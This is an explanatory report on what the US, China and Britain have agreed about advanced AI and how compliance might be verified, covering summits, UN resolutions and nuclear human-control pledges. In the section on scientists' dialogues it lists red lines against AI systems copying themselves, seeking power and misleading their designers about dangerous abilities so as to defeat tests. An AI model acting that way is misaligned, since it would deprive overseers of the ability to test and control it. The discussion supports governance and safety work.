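# US, Chinese and British commitments on advanced AI: what has been agreed and how compliance could be verified

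## What the three countries would be agreeing about

Since 2023, the United States, China and the United Kingdom have all promised, at summits, in joint statements and in national policy, to keep advanced artificial intelligence safe and under human control. Most of the promises create no legal duty, and none gives one country a way to check what happens inside another.

The United States, China and Britain have signed the same text on AI only alongside other countries. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in England.

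The US and China have gone somewhat further between themselves. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes this understanding as short of a formal agreement. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general and does not imply anything above human level. In November, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use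 AI.

Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). As of early December 2026 it remains a proposal, and no agreement among the three countries alone is known.

### Models, compute and weights

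Most of these texts concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train one, the developer starts with more or less random numbers and feeds in text, images and code. After each batch, a computer adjusts the numbers so that the model's predictions improve slightly, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model means using the fixed numbers to compute an answer to a request. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months in a large data centre. Once trained, the model runs all day for millions of users, and it can run wherever somebody has the weights and enough chips.

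Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for training recurs in proposed rules. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. A project of that size needs a building, a power supply and a great deal of money, which makes compute attractive to anyone who wants a threshold that outsiders can observe. The threshold is rough, because compute doesn't measure danger directly and better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less of it.

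Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Most American developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so they can still withdraw a model after releasing it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict foreign access to two of them, Fable and Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model it had just released to the public. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which many officials and journalists call "open-source", because its developer has published the weights and cannot recall the copies. Users can alter those copies and remove the safeguards without the developer's knowledge.

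### Three unequal parties

The US has the strongest AI developers and the companies that design the most sought-after AI chips. Five American technology companies had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, by The Next Web's count of their first-quarter figures, with the chip designer Nvidia as the central supplier. The US government also restricts which chips China may buy. The US would therefore lose the most, at least at first, from any agreement that slowed the most capable systems, and Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation leading on AI "wins" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

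Chinese companies compete differently, by publishing most of their models and pricing them low, which has won them users, including some American companies. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The test covered only cyber skills, so it does not show how the two countries compare in other areas. However, cyber skills matter to any agreement about dangerous abilities, and those of a closed American model are available in a free download within about half a year.

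Britain has nothing comparable to either. The London laboratory Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Britain does have AISI, a state body that tests advanced models, and a habit of convening meetings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Several of them use AISI's testing software, Inspect. The latest British budget added £500 million to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is about a thousandth of what the five American companies plan to spend.

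AISI also relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the American laboratories to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. AISI can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but by then people who might misuse them can download them too.

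Britain has so far had more success convening companies than governments. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development, which grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has pitched Britain to other governments as an honest broker. The pitch is plausible because Britain is not a side in the race in the way the US and China are. However, Britain also has very little to trade. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the US and China on board.

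The three leaders also talk about AI differently. Burnham wants humans to always retain control over AI systems. Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US planned to press G20 members not to create any new AI oversight bodies.

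### The dangers the texts address

Misuse comes up most often, and cyberattacks are the form of misuse with the most evidence. In late November 2026 somebody attacked the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence of AI assistance. His office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. AI involvement is therefore inferred from how the attack looked, and the investigations may not confirm it.

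The underlying ability is in less doubt. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. A list of such flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Anthropic declined to release the model publicly and instead gave access to organisations that wanted to repair their own systems, eventually 150 of them in 15 countries, none in China.

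There is less public evidence about the biological risk. Almost no government disputes that a capable model could help a terrorist design a new pathogen, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Developers also put effort into guarding against this risk. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, it added safeguards that block sensitive biology queries as well as cyber ones.

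Loss of human control is harder to illustrate, because the worry is about where current practice leads. Companies now use AI to build the next AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes a letter of 29 November in which AISI's leaders gave Burnham an example: OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. The figure shows how much of the work has moved to machines, but not that anyone at OpenAI has lost control of them. More troublingly, AISI's leaders also wrote that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

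Governments agree least about the risk from unpredictable autonomous systems, which Trump disputes. GCSP's commentary lists it among four risks that "nobody disputes" (mass persuasion is another) but concedes that it is the most debated.

Washington and Beijing have said more to each other about military escalation than about any other danger from advanced AI. Suppose an AI agent starts probing the network that carries a nuclear power's launch orders. The defenders may not know who sent it, or whether it is gathering information or preparing for a strike, and they may have only minutes to decide how to respond. GCSP treats such probing as something advanced models could do, but government analysts have so far documented only hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. A promise to keep humans involved addresses one part of the scenario, the risk that a machine also decides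 the response. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained after Shenzhen how the promise would work in practice.

### From a principle to a rule that others can check

Countries can agree that something is dangerous without committing to much. There are several steps from a shared worry to a rule that a rival can check, and "test dangerous models before release" means something quite different at each step.

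| Step | What "test dangerous models before release" becomes | If a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | Officials in each country accept that developers ought to test | Nothing happens |
| Technical standard | A written procedure: which models, which tests, what result counts as dangerous | Nothing, unless a customer or a law demands the standard |
| Political declaration | Governments sign a text promising that testing will take place | Embarrassment |
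| Binding rule | A treaty or domestic law makes testing a duty | Legal consequences, such as a fine or a blocked release |
| Verified rule | Other parties can also gather and judge evidence that the duty was met | The same consequences, and a better chance that someone notices |

Countries do not have to follow this order. They often sign a declaration first and leave the standard for later, so two governments can make the same promise with different tests in mind.

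The three countries are close on the principle of testing advanced AI before release, which GCSP calls the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks.

The three countries are writing their testing standards separately. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to look for cyber risks. In China, the standards committee TC260 has a tier for advanced systems that starts near 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before it releases a model. Britain's AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Until the procedures are reconciled,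 "tested" will not mean the same thing in all three countries, because a model could pass the American scheme's cyber tests without being checked for the biological risks that a test for extreme risks ought to cover.

The Manchester Compact would probably be a political declaration, since that is what G20 leaders normally issue. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a binding rule, though it comes from outside the three countries. It places legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In the US, Trump's order rejects mandatory licensing. In Britain, Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could demand a model. The June order to Anthropic showed that Washington can compel a developer when it wants to, but it did so through export controls, applied case by case, and there is no general duty to test.

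No government can yet verify that a rival's laboratories follow a rule requiring tests before release. An inspector would need evidence that the developer ran the tests, that the released model is the one tested, and that no other model was released without testing. Open weights make part of this easy because anyone can test the published file, but by then it is too late to stop the release. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the developer's interface allows. Even a rule that worked perfectly would not cover models that are never released, such as those a company uses only to build their successors or an army keeps for itself. It could therefore miss both loss of control inside a laboratory and much of the military danger.

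Experts disagree about how far up these steps the US and China should try to go. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, with no bargaining and no treaty. They point to the nuclear understanding of 2024, where in their account the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some constraints on both countries' AI. An exchange of methods may be enough if each government would test its models regardless of what the other did. But if a country that tests thoroughly has to release its models later than a rival that doesn't, each side has a reason to cheat and will want proof that the other has not.

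## From a shared declaration to separate ones, 2023 to April 2026

The US, China and Britain began with a political declaration and rarely made commitments that went further over the next two and a half years. Within seven months, they were no longer signing all the same texts. The last text of the period that all three signed, from February 2026, does not contain the word "safety".

### Bletchley, November 2023

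Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He invited China despite objections from within his party, and Beijing sent a vice-minister. All 28 countries present and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name a year later.

The signatories wrote that frontier models could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a model to pursue what people want. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Nothing else that all three governments endorsed before May 2026 is as direct about the danger.

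Their promises were much more limited. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and that each country would write its own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They put the burden of testing on companies, stating that whoever develops unusually powerful systems has "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. The governments encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities, but no government undertook to make a company test anything. The text sets no threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous and does not mention military AI.

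One useful result was a scientific report, backed by governments at the summit, on what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and China, the US and Britain all nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. It gave officials in the three countries a common account of the evidence, roughly what the declaration had promised.

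The first split was visible at Bletchley. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss a specific measure, letting state bodies test new models before release. The group did not include China, which had signed the declaration and was the only country besides the US with a large frontier AI industry.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

On 11 March 2024 the US submitted to the UN General Assembly a draft of the resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft had 55 sponsors, meaning countries that put their names to a text before the Assembly decides on it, including Britain but not China. China had joined by the time the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote ten days later. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists the co-sponsors as China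 "and 122 other countries".

Much of the resolution concerns poorer countries' access to AI, but it also encourages governments to promote testing of AI systems before deployment and ways for users and outsiders to report incidents and misuse afterwards. The US, China and Britain have therefore all endorsed pre-release testing and incident reporting in writing since March 2024. The endorsement is weak, because the resolution asks governments to act "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, and does not require them to report whether they did.

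China responded with its own resolution. At the UN General Assembly's *97th plenary meeting* (2024), on 1 July, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced a draft on behalf of 19 countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and Singapore, after four rounds of consultations. A UN official then listed the countries that had since become sponsors, including the US and Britain. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote too.

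The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping developing countries with infrastructure, training, funding and shared research. It says very little about danger. It recognises that AI systems without adequate safeguards "could pose potential risks and challenges", but gives no examples.

Two phrases in the resolution show how the US and China could sponsor the same text while disagreeing about trade. The Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which China could cite against American technology restrictions. According to Fortune (2024), Fu thanked the US for its "positive role" in the resolution, then strongly criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The US could point out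 that the resolution mentions technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", which lets any country refuse.

Both resolutions explicitly exclude military AI. They date from a period when each power would back the other's initiative if it imposed no obligations and did not cover weapons.

### Seoul, May 2024

Between the two resolutions, South Korea and Britain held the follow-up summit to Bletchley. It produced three government texts, and China signed none of them.

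Leaders met by video on 21 May. The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten countries and the EU as parties, including the US and Britain. The same eleven affirmed that they would coordinate research on AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. That led in November 2024 to a network of state testing institutes, again without China. On 22 May a larger group of ministers met in person, and 27 countries and the EU signed a third text, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign.

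The ministers went further than Bletchley by agreeing to work out thresholds for severe risk, meaning the point at which a model's abilities would be unacceptable without safeguards. Their examples included substantial help with chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The UK government announced that they had also resolved to support future editions of Bengio's report.

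Companies made the most demanding promises of the period. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit setting out how it assesses severe risks, which levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached those levels. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

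No government text of the period has a comparable promise not to develop a model. The closest is a clause in the US-led resolution of March, in which the UN General Assembly called on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. The companies' promise is weak because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so a firm under commercial pressure can keep its promise by changing its thresholds. In the copy of the Seoul Declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders only "note" the commitments, and do not adopt them or offer to check them. Still, at a summit where their governments did not sign anything together, Chinese and American developers accepted the same wording on when to halt.

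China gave no detailed public reason for staying out, so its reasons can only be inferred. The leaders' meeting was a gathering of American allies and partners, continuing the format from which Sunak had excluded China on Bletchley's second day. China probably had little reason to sign a text it had no part in drafting. It has also consistently argued that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance, and it had its own UN resolution under way.

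### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The two governments held one day of talks six months later.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. A senior diplomat from the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with colleagues from the science, industry and internet regulators. Each side described its view of the risks of AI and what it was doing at home. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round, which never took place under Biden.

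The separate accounts that the two governments published make it fairly clear that Washington wanted a technical conversation about risk, while Beijing treated the meeting as part of a wider quarrel. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and pressure on AI. Washington had told reporters beforehand that its technology controls were not up for negotiation, which ruled out the subject that mattered most to Beijing. China's choice of a specialist in relations with America to head its delegation is consistent with this.

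American officials had not sought an agreement at Geneva, and a first meeting has some value even if it only establishes who is responsible for what on the other side. But an introductory meeting needs a follow-up, and the two sides did not hold one.

### Lima and the decision to use nuclear weapons

The one substantive result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no document, but both governments included the affirmation in their own accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides had only to settle the timing and setting. This is plausible, since neither country had any known plan to let a machine make the decision.

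The US and Britain, together with France, had already promised more than this. In July 2022 they submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practices to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In it they committed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

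Unlike the Lima understanding, the 2022 promise covers the steps that inform and carry out the decision. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports to a president's advisers that missiles are on their way. The president has ten minutes and no other source of information, and orders a launch. A human made the decision, so both countries have kept the Lima understanding. They would have kept the 2022 promise only if people were properly involved in judging the warning, because it informed the decision. People would also have to be properly involved in carrying out the order.

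| | US, Britain and France, July 2022 | Biden and Xi, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Warning and analysis that inform the decision | Human control and involvement, where critical | Not covered |
| Carrying out the order | Human control and involvement, where critical | Not covered |
| Form | Joint paper to a treaty conference | Matching lines in two separate accounts |

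The 2022 wording is also ambiguous. "Involvement" could mean an officer checking the raw radar returns or just pressing a button to accept what the screen shows. US interest in getting others to adopt the wording has varied. The State Department put a nearly identical sentence into the first version of its own declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before dozens of countries endorsed a revised version that November.

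The Lima understanding is nonetheless the only one of these that includes China, and it appears to have been the first time Beijing made such a promise in public. It reduced uncertainty about Chinese policy, but neither side offered the other a way to confirm that the promise was being kept, and Biden had two months left in office.

A year later, in 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That includes the US, China and Britain, all of which had by then affirmed the principle of human control. The commentary argues that nuclear-armed states did this because they do not want anyone to impose conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.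 If so, the three governments will affirm the principle in their own words but resist other countries' attempts to build on it.

### Paris, February 2025

By the time France held the next summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, Donald Trump was US president and Keir Starmer was Britain's prime minister. China, which had not signed at Seoul, was one of about 60 governments that signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The US and Britain had signed at Seoul but did not sign this statement.

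China gave up very little by signing. The statement's priorities are access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. Safety gets one short paragraph, in which the participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as fabricated news and images. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and it omits the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to propose by Paris. It also covers only civil uses.

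Britain said the text was too weak. A government spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". That is a fair description of the statement. The US gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance argued in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also warned, DW reported, that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, concluded that the two countries had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the text did too little and the US because it disliked attempts to regulate.

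Not everyone believed the British account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street told the BBC that the decision was "about our own national interest" and had nothing to do with Washington. The government's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether Washington influenced the decision. A year after Paris, it signed a declaration with even less in it about national security, once the US was willing to sign too. In the same month, it signed a text on military AI that the US refused to sign.

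Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its testing had concerned security risks from the start, so its daily work changed less than the new name might suggest. But by changing the name, Britain signalled to Washington that it would not use the institute to police what models say. In June the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

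China moved closer to the AI safety institute model while the US and Britain were rebranding their own institutes. Around the time of the Paris summit, it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to those institutes. The association is more a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies than a laboratory itself, and the US and Britain did not bring it into their own network of institutes.

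### Two action plans in one week

In July 2025 the US and China published AI plans three days apart, each treating the other as a competitor for influence over the rest of the world.

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It contains more than 90 actions, mostly on removing regulation and building data centres. Abroad, the administration planned to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, to tighten enforcement of its chip controls, and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. The plan also addresses some frontier risks, directing CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for signs that they follow Communist Party positions.

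China's Premier, Li Qiang, presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on 26 July. He offered to share Chinese AI with developing countries and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. The plan gives the UN the central role in governance. It also calls for systems to test and assess safety risks, for countries to share information about threats, and for arrangements to respond to emergencies.

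The two plans overlap most on safety. Both governments wanted experts to evaluate dangerous abilities, and both supported open-weight models. But neither plan contains an offer to the other government. A shared evaluation of biological risk, for example, would have fitted both plans, but nobody proposed one. Washington was trying to keep other countries on American technology and China out of rule-making, while Beijing was trying to gain a larger part in it through bodies whose members are mostly developing countries.

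### A Coruña and New Delhi, February 2026

Two large summits took place within a fortnight in February 2026. The US and China both refused to sign a fairly specific text at one and signed a vague text at the other.

The first was the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February, the third in a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Delegations from 85 countries attended, but only 35 signed the joint declaration. Britain signed and the US and China did not, as Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More signed afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, still without the US or China.

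*Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026) is the most practical document of the period. It invites states to assess the risks of an AI system before using it, test it for its intended military uses, and train operators and commanders in its limits. States should also keep audit trails, create a way to report incidents, and set out a chain of command in which an identifiable person answers for each operation. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The document also suggests that countries visit each other's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. An inspector could at least ask to see an audit trail, whereas a general promise to be responsible provides no record to check.

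All of it is voluntary, and the provisions that would reveal the most to a rival apply only as far as is consistent with national security. It does not mention nuclear weapons. An expert commission that advised the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. According to RSIS, the drafters left out three of the commission's five main recommendations, including this one.

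The earlier military texts had more support from China and the US. Both countries endorsed the first, in The Hague in February 2023. The US endorsed the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. (Waldersee says China endorsed neither of these, but the Dutch hosts listed it among the endorsers of the first, and so does RSIS.) Support from the two countries fell as the texts became more detailed, and neither endorsed the third.

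The detail may have been part of the reason. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even ones without legal force. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the US and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to do so alone. These explanations are compatible, but tensions between the US and Europe do not explain China's refusal, and China had already turned down the less detailed Seoul text.

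The New Delhi summit two weeks later went much more smoothly. The official text of the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 90 countries as endorsers, including China, Britain and the US. It was the first summit declaration on general AI since Bletchley that all three countries endorsed.

The two documents have almost nothing else in common. The Indian text is about spreading AI, and covers cheaper access, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages, and where the signatories mention a charter, a platform or a set of principles, they mostly only "take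 note" of it.

That wording probably explains why the US could sign in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. The Paris participants committed to a UN dialogue on AI governance and spoke of avoiding market concentration, which the Trump administration could read as directed at American companies. In New Delhi the signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and left security measures to industry. The New Delhi text, which was about sharing technology with developing countries, was also close to China's own UN resolution. Britain's signature is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier position, because every objection it had raised to the Paris text applied more strongly to this one. The British could reply that a declaration on development was never the place for national security, but they made no such allowance in Paris.

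### What scientists agreed meanwhile

Researchers from the three countries kept meeting throughout this period and agreed on far more than their governments did. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists for a few days at a time. Western participants have included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is among the leading Chinese members. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit.

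At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants wrote down five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

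These are much closer to rules than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The last is included because the other four depend on it, since a test for dangerous abilities is worthless if the model can hide them. The five lines still need a lot of work before anyone could enforce them. An engineer can try to measure how much a model helps with a weapon design, but a committee would have to interpret "unduly" in the second line. A company whose models help to build their successors could argue that it respects the first line as long as a person has approved the project.

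At later meetings, the scientists turned to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that countries agree in advance how to respond to an AI emergency, require developers to show that their systems stay within the red lines, and pay for independent research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, in the same week as the two action plans, they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify and to create a body to coordinate the work.

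The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is about research and contains no prohibitions. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading American laboratories and researchers from Chinese universities. They sorted the open problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems in use. They argued for cooperation on the grounds that some safety research helps everyone without giving a competitor much of an advantage. Examples include better methods for measuring dangerous abilities and some methods of verification. The argument is strongest for tests and weaker for techniques that make a model easier to control, because a more controllable model is also a better product or a better weapon.

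Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington run a separate, unofficial dialogue on AI and international security for experts on military AI. Participants at a meeting in A Coruña discussed this dialogue, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

None of the signatories could commit a government. They are also probably not typical of their countries, since scientists who worry about AI are more likely to attend a meeting about its dangers. But the meetings show that Chinese and Western experts can write specific limits together. The governments' texts were shorter and vaguer mainly because the governments were willing to promise less, and at most slightly because they lacked a common technical vocabulary.

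### Who signed what

In the table, "signed" covers any formal endorsement, including sponsorship of a UN resolution and the presidents' affirmation in Lima. "Declined" means a government took part but withheld its name or vote, and "absent" means it was not a party to the talks.

| Text | US | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on nuclear practices, July 2022 | Signed | Absent | Signed |
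| Military AI text, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| US-led UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| China-led UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
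| Military AI text, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Lima understanding on nuclear use, November 2024 | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Declined |
| UN resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Military AI text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

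## The US-China talks and Britain's attempt to broker a wider deal, May to December 2026

In May 2026, three months after the New Delhi summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. They met again in September and November, and each meeting added slightly more specific terms. Nearly all of what they agreed concerns communication between the two governments. The only item that would limit what either country does with AI is a promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and the evidence for that promise comes mainly from one American official.

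### Why Washington wanted to talk

US interest in talks with China about AI seems to have revived within a few weeks in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering an official dialogue on AI, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump travelled to Beijing a week later.

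The sequence suggests that Mythos alarmed people in Washington, perhaps because American banks and power companies run on software with the kinds of flaws that Mythos finds. An American company had this ability first, but Chinese open-weight models were only months behind in cyber skills, so the company could not expect to be the only one with it for long. China had a different reason to worry, since Anthropic had not given Mythos to any Chinese organisation.

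However, this is an inference from timing. The official American summary of the Beijing summit does not mention AI, so it gives no reason for the change. AI was also on the agenda before Mythos appeared. According to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, the two leaders had faced months of expectations about science and technology, including AI safety. A dialogue also gives two presidents something to agree on at no cost to either country's companies. Mythos probably made the subject more urgent when a summit was already coming, but the summit might have produced a promise to talk even without Mythos.

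### Beijing, May

Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by a US president since 2017. It produced an agreement on AI, which the main official summaries did not mention.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and two new boards to manage trade and investment. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the much longer account that Wang gave on the evening of 15 May. He named eight fields in which the two presidents wanted more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but AI was not one of them.

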